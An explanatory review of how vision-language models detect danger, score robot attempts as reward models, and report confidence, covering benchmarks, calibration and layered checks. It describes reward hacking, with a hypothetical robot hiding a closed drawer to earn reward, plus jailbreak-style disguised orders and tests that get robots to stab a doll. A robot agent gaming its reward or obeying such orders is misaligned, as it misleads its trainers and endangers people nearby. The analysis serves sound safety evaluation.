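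In *ROSE*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in a more abstract experiment. They showed nine models grids of nearly identical symbols with a few odd ones. The models had to count the odd symbols or give the coordinates of those inside a certain region. Models scored up to 44.5 percentage points lower when giving coordinates than when counting, and a gap remained on scenes where the same model had counted correctly. Trouble with coordinates explained only part of the gap. The gap varied widely between models, though, and the best model, GPT-5.5, averaged 92.2% over all the tasks, compared with 98.8% for a trained person.

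Asking directly about safety made all the models in Zhou's study more likely to call harmless requests dangerous. These false alarms matter more in use than on a test where half the scenes are unsafe. If one request in 1,000 came from a dangerous scene, an assistant with Claude's chat results would catch 43.5% of the dangers and give a needless warning in 5.2% of the safe cases. Only about one warning in 120 would be justified, and users would soon stop reading them. A separate benchmark, MOSSBench, measures this error with harmless requests that models refuse because of something in the picture.

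### Tests for robots

Google DeepMind has built a series of robot-safety tests named ASIMOV. The first drew on hospital injury reports. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) found that two models agreed with human judgements on the test's injury questions about 90% of the time, which suggested that models can identify much of what hurts people.

ASIMOV-2.0 tests whether vision-language models can apply their knowledge of physical danger to pictures. To build the benchmark, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) took injury reports from about 100 American emergency departments and had Gemini 2.5 Pro turn them into short scenarios. One begins with a three-year-old who has taken a pill from a grandmother's pill case. The team wrote up 319 scenarios as text and used a video generator to turn others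 into 287 videos of five to ten seconds. Five people rated each case, and the team dropped cases on which the raters disagreed.

On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. Accuracy on the videos was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Claude Opus 4.1, with a smaller drop for Gemini. Gemini may have had an advantage because it wrote the scenarios and a Google program rendered them. The drop for the other two is the same failure as in MSSBench. The models had much of the relevant knowledge but did not apply it to the scene.

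The videos also come with a yes-or-no question about whether anyone is at realistic risk of injury. The right answer is "no" for 193 videos and "yes" for 94, so a model that always answers "no" scores 67%. Jindal and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms. A model with 80% accuracy makes 57 mistakes. If all of them are missed dangers, it gets 61% of the dangerous videos wrong. If they are all false alarms, it catches every danger but wrongly reports one in 30% of the harmless videos.

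The models also had to name the last moment when a robot could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by 0.75 seconds on average, and 56% were within half a second of the human answer. This average treats early and late answers alike, although a robot loses nothing by reaching for a falling child half a second early. Jindal and colleagues also compared early and late answers, and found that Gemini tended to choose earlier moments than GPT-5.

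In the third part, the model receives a rule about the robot's body, such as a 20-kilogram limit, and must point to the objects in a picture that the robot may lift. A response counts as a violation if any point lands on a forbidden object. Violation rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%, and rules about the shape and type of the gripper caused the most errors. More reasoning before the answer lowered the rates, especially for small models. A version of Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, DeepMind's model for robot reasoning, had the lowest rate of all after further training on only 200 examples.

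This measure covers only missed dangers, so a model that points at nothing never breaks a rule. Part of the training penalised pointing at forbidden objects, and a model could avoid that penalty by pointing less. The team found that training hardly changed the model's general pointing accuracy, so the model is unlikely to have become far too cautious, but this check doesn't measure how many permitted objects it now leaves out.

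Later tests in the series come closer to the conditions of a working robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July 2026. It measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands to the robot's motor system, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person when it is unsure. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, which followed in November, contains hundreds of dangerous orders disguised as harmless ones. According to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of them, while the earlier Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82%.

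A model could reach 99.5% by refusing everything, so this figure also needs a second one beside it. The same release reports the rate of tasks completed safely, which is closer to a joint measure of safety and task completion. A robot that stops doesn't complete its task, so excessive caution would lower this rate too. A new method that checks the robot's reasoning while it moves raised the rate by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people.

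Outside testers have found larger weaknesses. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes experiments by Robocurve, a company that tests robots in physical settings. In one, a baby doll lay beside a baguette and the robot was told to stab the object that wasn't the bread. Robots crossed the accepted risk threshold in 27% of the tests, and in 88% when the testers deliberately blurred the camera pictures. The rate probably rose because a model can refuse to stab a doll only if it recognises one. If so, the robots acted as if there was no danger when the picture was too poor to show it, much as the driving models answered "going ahead" on damaged images.

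### A sentence as a reward

The second use is in robot learning. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to get more reward. Somebody has to define that reward, and a formula for sitting in the lotus position is much harder to write than one for the height of a robot's body.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the formula with a sentence. A simulator draws a picture of the robot at each step, and CLIP compares it with a description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". If s is the embedding of the picture and g the embedding of the goal sentence, the reward is their cosine similarity:

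$$R=\frac{s\cdot g}{\lVert s\rVert\,\lVert g\rVert}$$

This is the same score that CLIP uses to pick a label. Here there are no other labels to compare, and the agent's objective is to raise the score.

Much of the embedding concerns things that have nothing to do with the task, such as the floor and the lighting. To reduce their influence, the team added a baseline sentence, "a humanoid robot", with embedding b. The straight line through b and g represents the change from a robot in general to a robot kneeling. With all three embeddings scaled to length 1, the corrected reward is

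$$R_\alpha=1-\tfrac12\,\bigl\lVert \alpha\,\mathrm{proj}_L(s)+(1-\alpha)\,s-g\bigr\rVert^2,$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L(s)$ is the point on the line closest to s, and α sets the strength of the correction. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the plain cosine, because $\lVert s-g\rVert^2=2-2\,s\cdot g$. At α = 1 only the position along the line counts. If t is that position, with 0 at the baseline and 1 at the goal, then

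$$R_1=1-\tfrac12(1-t)^2\lVert g-b\rVert^2,$$

so the reward is highest when t = 1, whatever else is in the picture. Rocamonde and colleagues usually got the best results between the two extremes, since the line may also leave out something relevant.

The researchers tried eight poses with a simulated humanoid, using plain cosine similarity as the reward. For each pose, they took the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs. One researcher watched 100 of its attempts and counted an attempt as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half the time.

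| Pose | Success |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | 0% |

This robot may be unable to stand on one leg because its feet are round. The other two weak results seem to be due to CLIP. A robot with crossed arms looks much like one that is just standing, and the team suspects that CLIP can't distinguish such poses. This is consistent with CLIP's poor performance on spatial relations in captions. If standing earns almost as much reward as crossing the arms, the reward does little to train the agent to cross them.

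Realistic graphics also made a large difference. With the simulator's original colours, the robot learned to kneel in 36% of attempts. More realistic textures raised this to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. In a simpler task, an agent learned to drive a car up a hill only after the researchers had drawn a realistic mountain. The simulator's plain images are in a style unfamiliar to CLIP, which in these cases impaired the training of an agent rather than the labelling of an image.

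The robot's success rate at kneeling was 100% when it was trained with ViT-bigG-14, the largest of four CLIP models, and 0% with each of the three smaller ones. But agreement between the models' scores and human labels on a fixed set of pictures improved gradually with model size, with no jump that would have predicted this result. The baseline correction also improved this agreement, most for the smaller models, but the team did not show that it improves the robot's final behaviour.

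### What a learning agent does to a small error rate

Unlike a classifier, which is given its pictures, a learning agent produces its own and keeps producing those that score well. If the model overrates some kind of picture, the agent is rewarded for making more of that kind.

In a hypothetical example, a robot is learning to open a drawer, and a vision-language model rewards each attempt that looks successful. Early attempts fall into three groups.

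| What the robot does | Share of early attempts | Chance of a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer | 5% | 90% |
| Holds its gripper so that it hides the closed drawer | 2% | 95% |
| Fails in some other way | 93% | 1% |

The model wrongly rewards only 3% of failed attempts, but success is still so rare that failures already account for 39% of all rewards. Hiding the drawer has the highest expected reward, so an agent that fully maximised its reward would do this every time and never open the drawer. The model would then reward 95% of the agent's failures instead of 3%, with no change to the model itself.

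The pattern of the errors does more harm than their number. If the model rewarded 3% of failures at random, no failure would earn as much reward as opening the drawer, and learning would only be slower. It also matters how easily the agent can find the flaw. In the example, opening the drawer is more common at first and earns almost as much reward as exploiting the flaw, so a real learning process might settle on opening the drawer. A test on recorded attempts can't show which will happen, because the recordings contain few of the pictures that the trained agent will later seek out. Those pictures will also probably differ from anything in the model's training data, and the model's scores are least dependable on such pictures.

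The humanoid experiments are somewhat reassuring. Rocamonde and colleagues chose the version of the agent with the highest CLIP reward, which would favour versions that exploit flaws in the reward, yet the human rater still found five poses performed correctly. However, those poses were conspicuous and were scored by the largest available CLIP model. The researchers left open how reliable such rewards remain when an agent optimises hard for them, and they called independent monitoring of the trained agents crucial.

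### Generative models that score robots

More recent work mostly uses generative models, which can take a video of a whole attempt and answer a question about it. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on this task with 2,831 videos of 14 types of real robots. Each model received the robot's instruction and the video, then gave a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (every requirement met).

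Collections of robot videos consist mostly of successes, so the team had to create failures. They changed the instruction paired with a video, for example by matching a video of a robot putting a pepper into a pot with the instruction to clean the pot. They also cut videos short before the robot finished. Another 1,000 test videos came from RoboArena, where people had scored real attempts, including natural failures. People checked all the test cases.

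The measure was the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's score $\hat r_i$ and the correct score $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert \hat r_i-r_i\rvert$$

| Model | Error, all videos | Error, RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
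| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

RoboReward 8B is Qwen3-VL 8B after further training on 45,000 scored videos from the same sources. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did clearly worse on RoboArena than overall, perhaps because natural failures are subtler than wrong instructions. Results also varied across robots and laboratories. GPT-5's error was 0.28 on one collection and 1.37 on another, so a model with a good average may still do poorly on a particular robot.

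The created failures were important in training. When the team trained a smaller version of the model without them, its error over all the videos rose from 0.845 to 1.450. Its error on RoboArena stayed about the same (0.797 instead of 0.806), so testing on RoboArena alone would not have revealed the problem.

Mean absolute error, like overall accuracy on danger, doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. Suppose a robot makes ten attempts at a task, five perfect (a score of 5) and five without any progress (a score of 1). A model that gives two of the failures a 5 has an error of 0.8, and so does a model that gives two of the successes a 1. Only the first model rewards failures, 40% of them, and so teaches the robot something wrong.

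Lee and colleagues then let a real robot arm learn from the scores. It practised two tasks with three kinds of reward and made 20 test attempts at each afterwards.

| Source of reward | Moving a toy monkey | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further learning | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from only 20 attempts, so the difference between 50% and 75% could well be chance, though the difference between 10% and 50% probably isn't. The ranking is consistent with the errors on recorded videos, and in simulation the team found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the robot's final skill. This seems more encouraging than the sudden jump between CLIP models, but the two results are compatible, because better scoring helps on average even though a given robot may learn nothing below some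 level of accuracy.

Several groups warn about false positives, which are failures that the model counts as successes. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) says they can severely damage learning. Without training the model further, its method rewrites the scoring instruction until the model does well on three to ten recorded demonstrations. The aim is to reduce false positives while still accepting true successes. *VLAW* (2026) found that a model based on Qwen3-VL 4B judged too many attempts successful when it simply answered yes or no. The team therefore counted an attempt as a success only when the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced false positives in a check of 40 hand-labelled attempts. The check was small enough that each false positive would change the false-positive rate by at least 2.5 percentage points. It also can't show whether a robot would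 later learn to produce failures that pass the stricter rule.

*Beyond Pixels* (2026) notes that many scoring models trained on robot videos overfit to the appearance of their training scenes, and wrongly score scenes that look different but mean the same. For example, a new tablecloth could change the score even though the cup is in the right place.

Newer models can also follow a task while it is under way. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the model sorts video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 20% if the levels were equally common. It identifies when an event occurs, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. So the model is much better at recognising a definite event than at estimating how far along a task is, a contrast similar to the one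 between interpreting and measuring in general vision tests.

### What each mistake costs

Missing a danger can injure someone within seconds, while a needless stop usually costs a little time. If p is the probability of danger, $C_m$ the cost of a missed danger and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm, stopping is the better choice when

$$p>\frac{C_f}{C_f+C_m}$$

If missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the robot should stop whenever the probability of danger is above about 0.1%. In training, a false report of success is the worse error. Withholding a reward from a successful attempt wastes one attempt, but rewarding a failure makes the robot more likely to repeat it, so *VLAW* requires a probability of 80% before it counts an attempt as a success. A model should therefore report danger on weak evidence and success only on strong evidence. MSSBench found that models tended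 to under-report danger, and *VLAW* found that success was reported too readily before it raised the threshold.

The two uses also differ in who can correct the model. A person who asks for running advice at a cliff edge can see the cliff and catch the model's mistake. In training, researchers have time to check the results, and both Rocamonde's and Lee's teams inspected what their robots had learned before anyone relied on it. The check has to use human judgement or a separate measurement, because the model that gave the rewards would again give the top score to a robot that exploits its errors. It also has to cover the conditions in which the robot will work, because 20 attempts at one drawer could easily miss an exploit that works only in poor light.

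People have the least time to intervene when a model is controlling a robot, so Google DeepMind combines the model's judgement with simpler systems. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) lists collision avoidance among them. Collision avoidance can stop an arm before it hits a person, but it can't detect that a can on the hob is flammable or that a microwave contains a knife, so the model's judgement may be the only safeguard against those dangers. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that even the models' ability to stop for people nearby is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

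Once a robot leaves training, judging whether a step succeeded can also mean judging whether it is dangerous. Gemini Robotics ER 2 decides during a job whether one step is complete and the next can begin, and nobody reviews that decision first. A one-second error hardly matters when the robot is tying a bag, but it could scald someone when the robot is pouring coffee. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists success detection as an intended use and prohibits safety-critical work, including any work where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Whoever installs the robot has to decide whether that prohibition covers pouring hot coffee.

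## Whether a model's confidence reveals its mistakes

A model that sometimes misjudges a scene can still be useful if it signals when it is likely to be wrong, because a robot using it could then stop or pass the picture to a person. This works only if wrong answers come with lower confidence than right ones, including on unfamiliar pictures.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Here is an invented example with 100 answers.

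| Average confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each group:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\rvert = 0.6\times15+0.3\times5+0.1\times5=11\ \text{points}$$

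A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. If it reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its wrong answers have the same confidence as its right ones. Researchers measure how well confidence separates the two with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 if confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 if every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

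### Correcting CLIP's percentages

CLIP's softmax can turn a small lead in cosine similarity into 99% confidence. Tu and colleagues tested how well confidence matches accuracy in 51 zero-shot CLIP models, 32 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet and 127 other ImageNet classifiers. They used ImageNet images and six sets of images that differ from ImageNet's, including sketches, artworks and household objects in odd positions.

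Tu and colleagues found that CLIP's calibration depended on its training data. Earlier research had found CLIP better calibrated than other classifiers, but CLIP models trained on an 80-million-image subset of LAION were much worse calibrated than ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Using a single caption template instead of the usual 80 reduced calibration error, but it also reduced accuracy.

A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one number, T, before the softmax. Developers choose T on labelled pictures so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy on those pictures. In the earlier example with cosines of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, a T of 2 would lower CLIP's confidence in "dog" from 99.3% to 91.8%. The order of the labels stays the same, so the model gives the same answers.

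Tu and colleagues chose the temperature T for each model using half of ImageNet's validation pictures. After this correction, zero-shot CLIP models were better calibrated than other models of similar accuracy. The correction also helped on the shifted sets. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, it reduced CLIP's calibration error but did not clearly improve the other models' calibration.

This is encouraging, but sketches and artworks are common in CLIP's web training data, so the correction might not work on pictures of a kind that is rare there.

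### Flagging unknown objects

CLIP assigns every picture one of the labels it receives, even if none of them fits. To catch such cases, a developer can treat a picture as unknown when its highest softmax probability falls below a threshold. Tu and colleagues tested this method with ImageNet's classes as the known ones. The unknown pictures came from five collections of wildlife, places, textures and objects outside those classes. Among CLIP models trained on the same source, the more accurate ones were also better at detecting unknown pictures. This pattern did not hold after fine-tuning on ImageNet, which made some models more accurate but worse at detection.

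The check works poorly for familiar objects in odd arrangements, such as traffic lights on the back of a truck. The probability depends on how well the picture matches each label, and "truck" and "traffic light" are both correct. Suppose both labels have a cosine of 0.29 and every other label scores much lower. Each then gets about 50%, and a threshold of 60% would flag the picture, but a truck waiting at an ordinary junction could produce the same scores. If the lights fill most of the frame, "traffic light" may get 99% and the picture will pass.

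None of the five collections was designed to test arrangements, so a good result on them is no evidence that the check would catch an arrangement. A developer could add a caption such as "traffic lights carried on a truck", but would have to think of the situation beforehand. CLIP is also poor at telling apart captions that differ only in how objects are related.

### Stated confidence and token probability

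A user can ask a generative model to state its confidence in an answer as a number, or a program can read the probability the model assigned to the words of that answer. Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, so most direct comparisons of the two measures use open models.

Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested two small models on 100 food photographs, each with four possible answers. Ferdous damaged the photographs in six ways, including compression, blur and darkness, at three strengths. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 87% and 90% in every condition, regardless of the model's accuracy.

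On pictures with strong glare, where the model made 13 mistakes, the AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for token probability. On clean pictures, the figures were 0.49 and 0.92, but these are weaker evidence because the model made only one mistake in 100 pictures. The gap may be wider for larger models. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) reports that going from 2 to 7 billion parameters raised the average AUROC from 0.80 to 0.98 for token probability but only from 0.61 to 0.69 for stated confidence.

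Stated confidence and token probability both failed in severe darkness. Qwen2-VL's accuracy fell to 22%, about what guessing would give, while its stated confidence was still 87%. The AUROC for token probability fell to 0.62, which was not clearly better than chance. Temperature scaling increased the calibration error from 0.650 to 0.756. The model had been underconfident on clean pictures, stating about 90% confidence while being right 99% of the time, so the correction raised its confidence on dark pictures too.

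Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, added simulated fog of increasing density to 1,000 COCO photographs. Five open models with 2 to 5 billion parameters had to identify an object inside a red box from four options. Accuracy stayed near normal down to a visibility of about 60 metres and fell to roughly chance by 4 metres. These distances rely on a program's estimate of depth in each photograph. In a separate run, the models could choose a fifth option, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide." The table shows the results at a visibility of 2 metres.

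| Model | Accuracy | Token probability | Stated confidence | Chose "I cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 25% | 81% | 90% | 93% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | 24% | 68% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 29% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 31% | 84% | 61% | 100% |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 25% | 38% | no usable number | 100% |

The first four models nearly always chose the fifth option when it was available, but answered confidently when it wasn't. SmolVLM2's result means little because it also chose that option for 96% of the clear pictures. Changing the option's wording to just "I don't know" reduced how often Qwen3-VL-2B chose it from 93% to 64%.

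The form of the question had an even larger effect. Fauzan and Surya also asked yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the object in the box a car?", again with an "I cannot tell" option. In the densest fog, the first four models chose that option at most 1% of the time. Without that option, they answered "no" to nearly everything, with an average token probability of at least 92%. If a railway system used such a model to check whether a person was on the track, fog could lead to a confident "no".

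ImageNet-C, a common robustness test, would not have revealed any of this. Fauzan and Surya estimate that its five levels of fog correspond to visibilities of about 55 to 110 metres, and the models' accuracy at those levels was within 5 points of normal.

Larger models have similar problems. *Know What You do Not Know* (2025) found that GPT-4V and the Gemini and Claude models of that period had larger calibration errors as pictures became more damaged. When four models in *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) received corrupted text, video and audio together, the share of their wrong answers given with high confidence rose from 17% to 32%.

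Training can bring stated confidence closer to accuracy. *VL-Calibration* (2026) reports lowering the expected calibration error (ECE) of Qwen3-VL models from 0.421 to 0.098. But Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, found that the confidence a model stated after training depended little on its own account of the picture. When they replaced that account with a different one, the change in confidence was negligible in about 40% of cases for the original 4-billion-parameter model and in 82% to 90% after the training.

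These results suggest that a model can reach a low expected calibration error (ECE) by learning how often it is right on questions of a given difficulty. Confidence scores learned this way would be unreliable for a new kind of scene. The test isn't conclusive, because the model still had the picture and could reasonably have ignored a false description of it.

### Agreement across repeated answers

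A third measure is how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses the words of its answer. It works with closed models but multiplies the computation needed. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared it with the other measures, using ten answers per question. Their score is the share of the possible reduction in errors that a system gets by discarding the least confident answers first, with 0 for random discarding and 1 for a perfect ranking. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on two of their four tests.

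| Measure | Pet breeds, direct answer | Pet breeds, with reasoning | Maths, direct answer | Maths, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Agreement over ten answers | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.68 |

Token probability worked well until the model reasoned step by step. Welch and colleagues explain that the reasoning reaches a conclusion before the final answer, so the words of that answer become easy to predict whether they are right or wrong. To test this, they hid every mention of the answer in the reasoning on another set of questions. Token probability's score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, although the answers stayed the same.

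They recommend using agreement among repeated answers for models that reason. The maths results support this, but on pet breeds agreement lost half its value too. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) also found that variation among repeated answers predicted mistakes better than token probability did on ordinary questions about pictures.

Mistakes are harder to detect when a picture contradicts expectation, because a strong prior can push every answer toward the same mistake. Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, collected eight answers for each such picture. For a chair floating in mid-air, about seven of the eight put it on the floor, so a system relying on agreement would have accepted the wrong answer with 87.5% confidence.

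Sampling eight answers instead of one lowered the chance that every answer was the expected wrong one by 14 to 18 percentage points. On the same benchmark, these models' single answers were the expected wrong one 37% to 43% of the time. If the starting rates were similar, all eight answers were wrong in the same way for roughly 20% to 30% of the pictures. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (2026) is more optimistic. It describes a model that counted four baseball players instead of three with 92% token probability, and predicts that repeated answers would vary between three and four. That variation would help reveal the mistake in many cases, but Ling's results suggest that it would be absent in a large minority.

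Another option is to change the picture instead of repeating the question. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred pictures and measured how much the probabilities of the possible answers changed. If they hardly change, the model probably didn't use what the blur removed. On science questions this measure had an AUROC of 0.87 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but on maths questions it was 0.29 for LLaVA-1.5, worse than chance. A developer would therefore have to test the measure on their own model and task before relying on it.

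### Scoring that rewards guessing

Models may give confident answers partly because the usual scoring encourages it. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a refusal, so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it. Developers who use such scores to train models or choose between them will favour models that guess. GPT-4o, for example, lost points when it declined to answer medical questions given without their pictures.

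Suppose one model answers all of 100 questions and gets 60 right. A second answers only 60 of them, gets 54 right and declines the rest. Ordinary scoring puts the first model ahead, by 60 to 54. If each wrong answer costs a point, the second wins by 48 to 20. In general, if a wrong answer costs c points, answering is worthwhile only when

$$p-c\,(1-p)>0,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

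A penalty of 1 point sets the threshold at 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. The penalty can reflect how much harm a mistake would do, and including it in the instructions lets the model take it into account.

Penalizing wrong answers doesn't by itself make a model's confidence reliable enough to decide when to answer. In the densest fog, Qwen3-VL-2B had an average token probability of 81% but an accuracy of 25%. If a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 3, the model would often be confident enough to answer, and it would lose an average of 2 points per answer.

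Training can reward confidence directly. *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (2026) describes a reward with two terms. One pays for a drop in confidence when the picture is disturbed, which is the behaviour missing in fog. The other adds the model's confidence C after a right answer and subtracts it after a wrong one. The second term averages (2p − 1)C, which is highest at C = 1 whenever p is above one half. A model with a 60% chance of being right would therefore earn the most from that term by being completely confident. A squared penalty avoids this:

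$$\text{average penalty}=p\,(1-C)^2+(1-p)\,C^2$$

This is smallest when C = p, so the model does best by reporting its actual chance of being right.

### One hazard in a thousand scenes

As with an assistant's warnings about dangerous requests, most alarms can be false when hazards are rare. Suppose 1 scene in 1,000 contains a hazard, and a model catches 95% of hazards and correctly passes 95% of safe scenes. The share of its alarms that are true is

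$$\frac{0.001\times0.95}{0.001\times0.95+0.999\times0.05}\approx1.9\%$$

The next table counts alarms in 100,000 scenes, of which 100 contain a hazard. The model catches 95 of them in each case.

| Safe scenes correctly passed | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 95% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 90% | 95 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

If fog or a new camera lowers the pass rate for safe scenes from 95% to 90%, the share of alarms that are true halves. On a test with equal numbers of safe and hazardous scenes, accuracy would fall from 95% to 92.5%, so the change would look minor.

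An operator could at least notice this shift, because the number of alarms would double. A drop in hazards caught would be much harder to notice. If the model caught 50 of the 100 hazards instead of 95, total alarms would fall only from 5,090 to 5,045.

### A second model

Raising an alarm only when a second model also flags the scene would reduce false alarms. If the second model is as accurate as the first and makes unrelated mistakes, both would flag 0.25% of safe scenes, producing about 250 false alarms in 100,000 scenes. Both would also flag 90 of the 100 hazards, so 27% of the joint alarms would be true. However, the two models together would miss about 10 hazards instead of 5.

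As with a car's sensors in fog, the benefit shrinks if both models tend to fail on the same scenes. If each model wrongly flags a share q of safe scenes and their errors have correlation r, both flag the same safe scene with probability

$$q^2+r\,q\,(1-q)$$

With q = 5% and r = 0.5, this is 2.6% instead of 0.25%. The second model would then add little, because the two models would raise about 2,620 joint false alarms and only 3.4% of their joint alarms would be true.

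Models probably share many mistakes, since they learn from similar pictures and text. *Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) measured how much accuracy 89 image classifiers lost on ImageNet photographs that lacked the usual misleading cues, such as photographs of otters out of water. The losses varied by class, and those class-by-class losses correlated at an average of 0.69 between pairs of models. Nearly all of these models had learned from ImageNet. The correlation may also be somewhat inflated, because every model was tested on the same photographs, the ten with the strongest cues and the ten with the weakest in each class, and a few unusually hard ones could affect every model's results.

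For each of six generative models, Zhang ranked pictures by how little the model's answer changed when he blurred the relevant region. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.40. This measures whether the models are sensitive to the same pictures, not whether they make the same errors, and part of the correlation may come from the method. When his program couldn't find the relevant region, it blurred the whole picture, which nearly always had a large effect, so those pictures would tend to rank alike for every model. Zhang also shows six examples that three models all got wrong with more than 99% confidence.

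The evidence is more direct for pictures that contradict expectation. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 gave the expected but wrong count for 84.5% of edited pictures, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 73.7%. Both models must therefore have made this kind of error on at least 84.5 + 73.7 − 100 = 58.2% of the pictures. If each picture had one expected count, Claude gave the same wrong answer in at least 69% of the cases where GPT-5 made this error, even though the two models come from different companies.

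Choosing more accurate models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two language models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance in nearly all pairs, and that more accurate models did so more often. Its tests used text, so the size of the effect may differ for pictures. A developer can measure the overlap by running both models on labelled scenes from the place where they will be used and counting how often the second catches a mistake by the first.

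### Separate detectors and human reviewers

A separate detector helps most if it fails for different reasons than the model does. Ferdous recommends checking picture quality before the model receives the picture. A program that measures brightness or contrast doesn't rely on what usually appears in an office or on a railway, so it can reject a dark picture that the model would confidently misread. It can't help with a clear picture of an object in an unusual place.

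An object detector might reveal a vision-language model's mistakes, but it also makes its own. On ORIC-Bench, Grounding DINO missed far fewer unexpected objects than GPT-5 but reported many more objects that weren't there. An alarm that went off whenever either model reported a hazard would miss few hazards but raise many false alarms.

Human reviewers can remove false alarms, but they would have to look at about 54 alarms to find one real hazard at a 95% pass rate, and about 106 at 90%. If each alarm takes ten seconds, reviewing the alarms from 100,000 scenes takes 14 hours at a 95% pass rate and 28 hours at 90%.

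Reviewers who look only at alarms also never see the hazards that the model missed, and spot checks rarely find them. At a 95% pass rate, 5 missed hazards are among about 95,000 passed scenes, so a random sample of 1,000 of those scenes would contain one only about 5% of the time. It is more practical to insert pictures with known hazards, including some in fog and some with objects out of place, and count how many the model and the reviewers catch. In dense fog, a reviewer may not see the hazard either and would need another camera angle or sensor to judge the scene.
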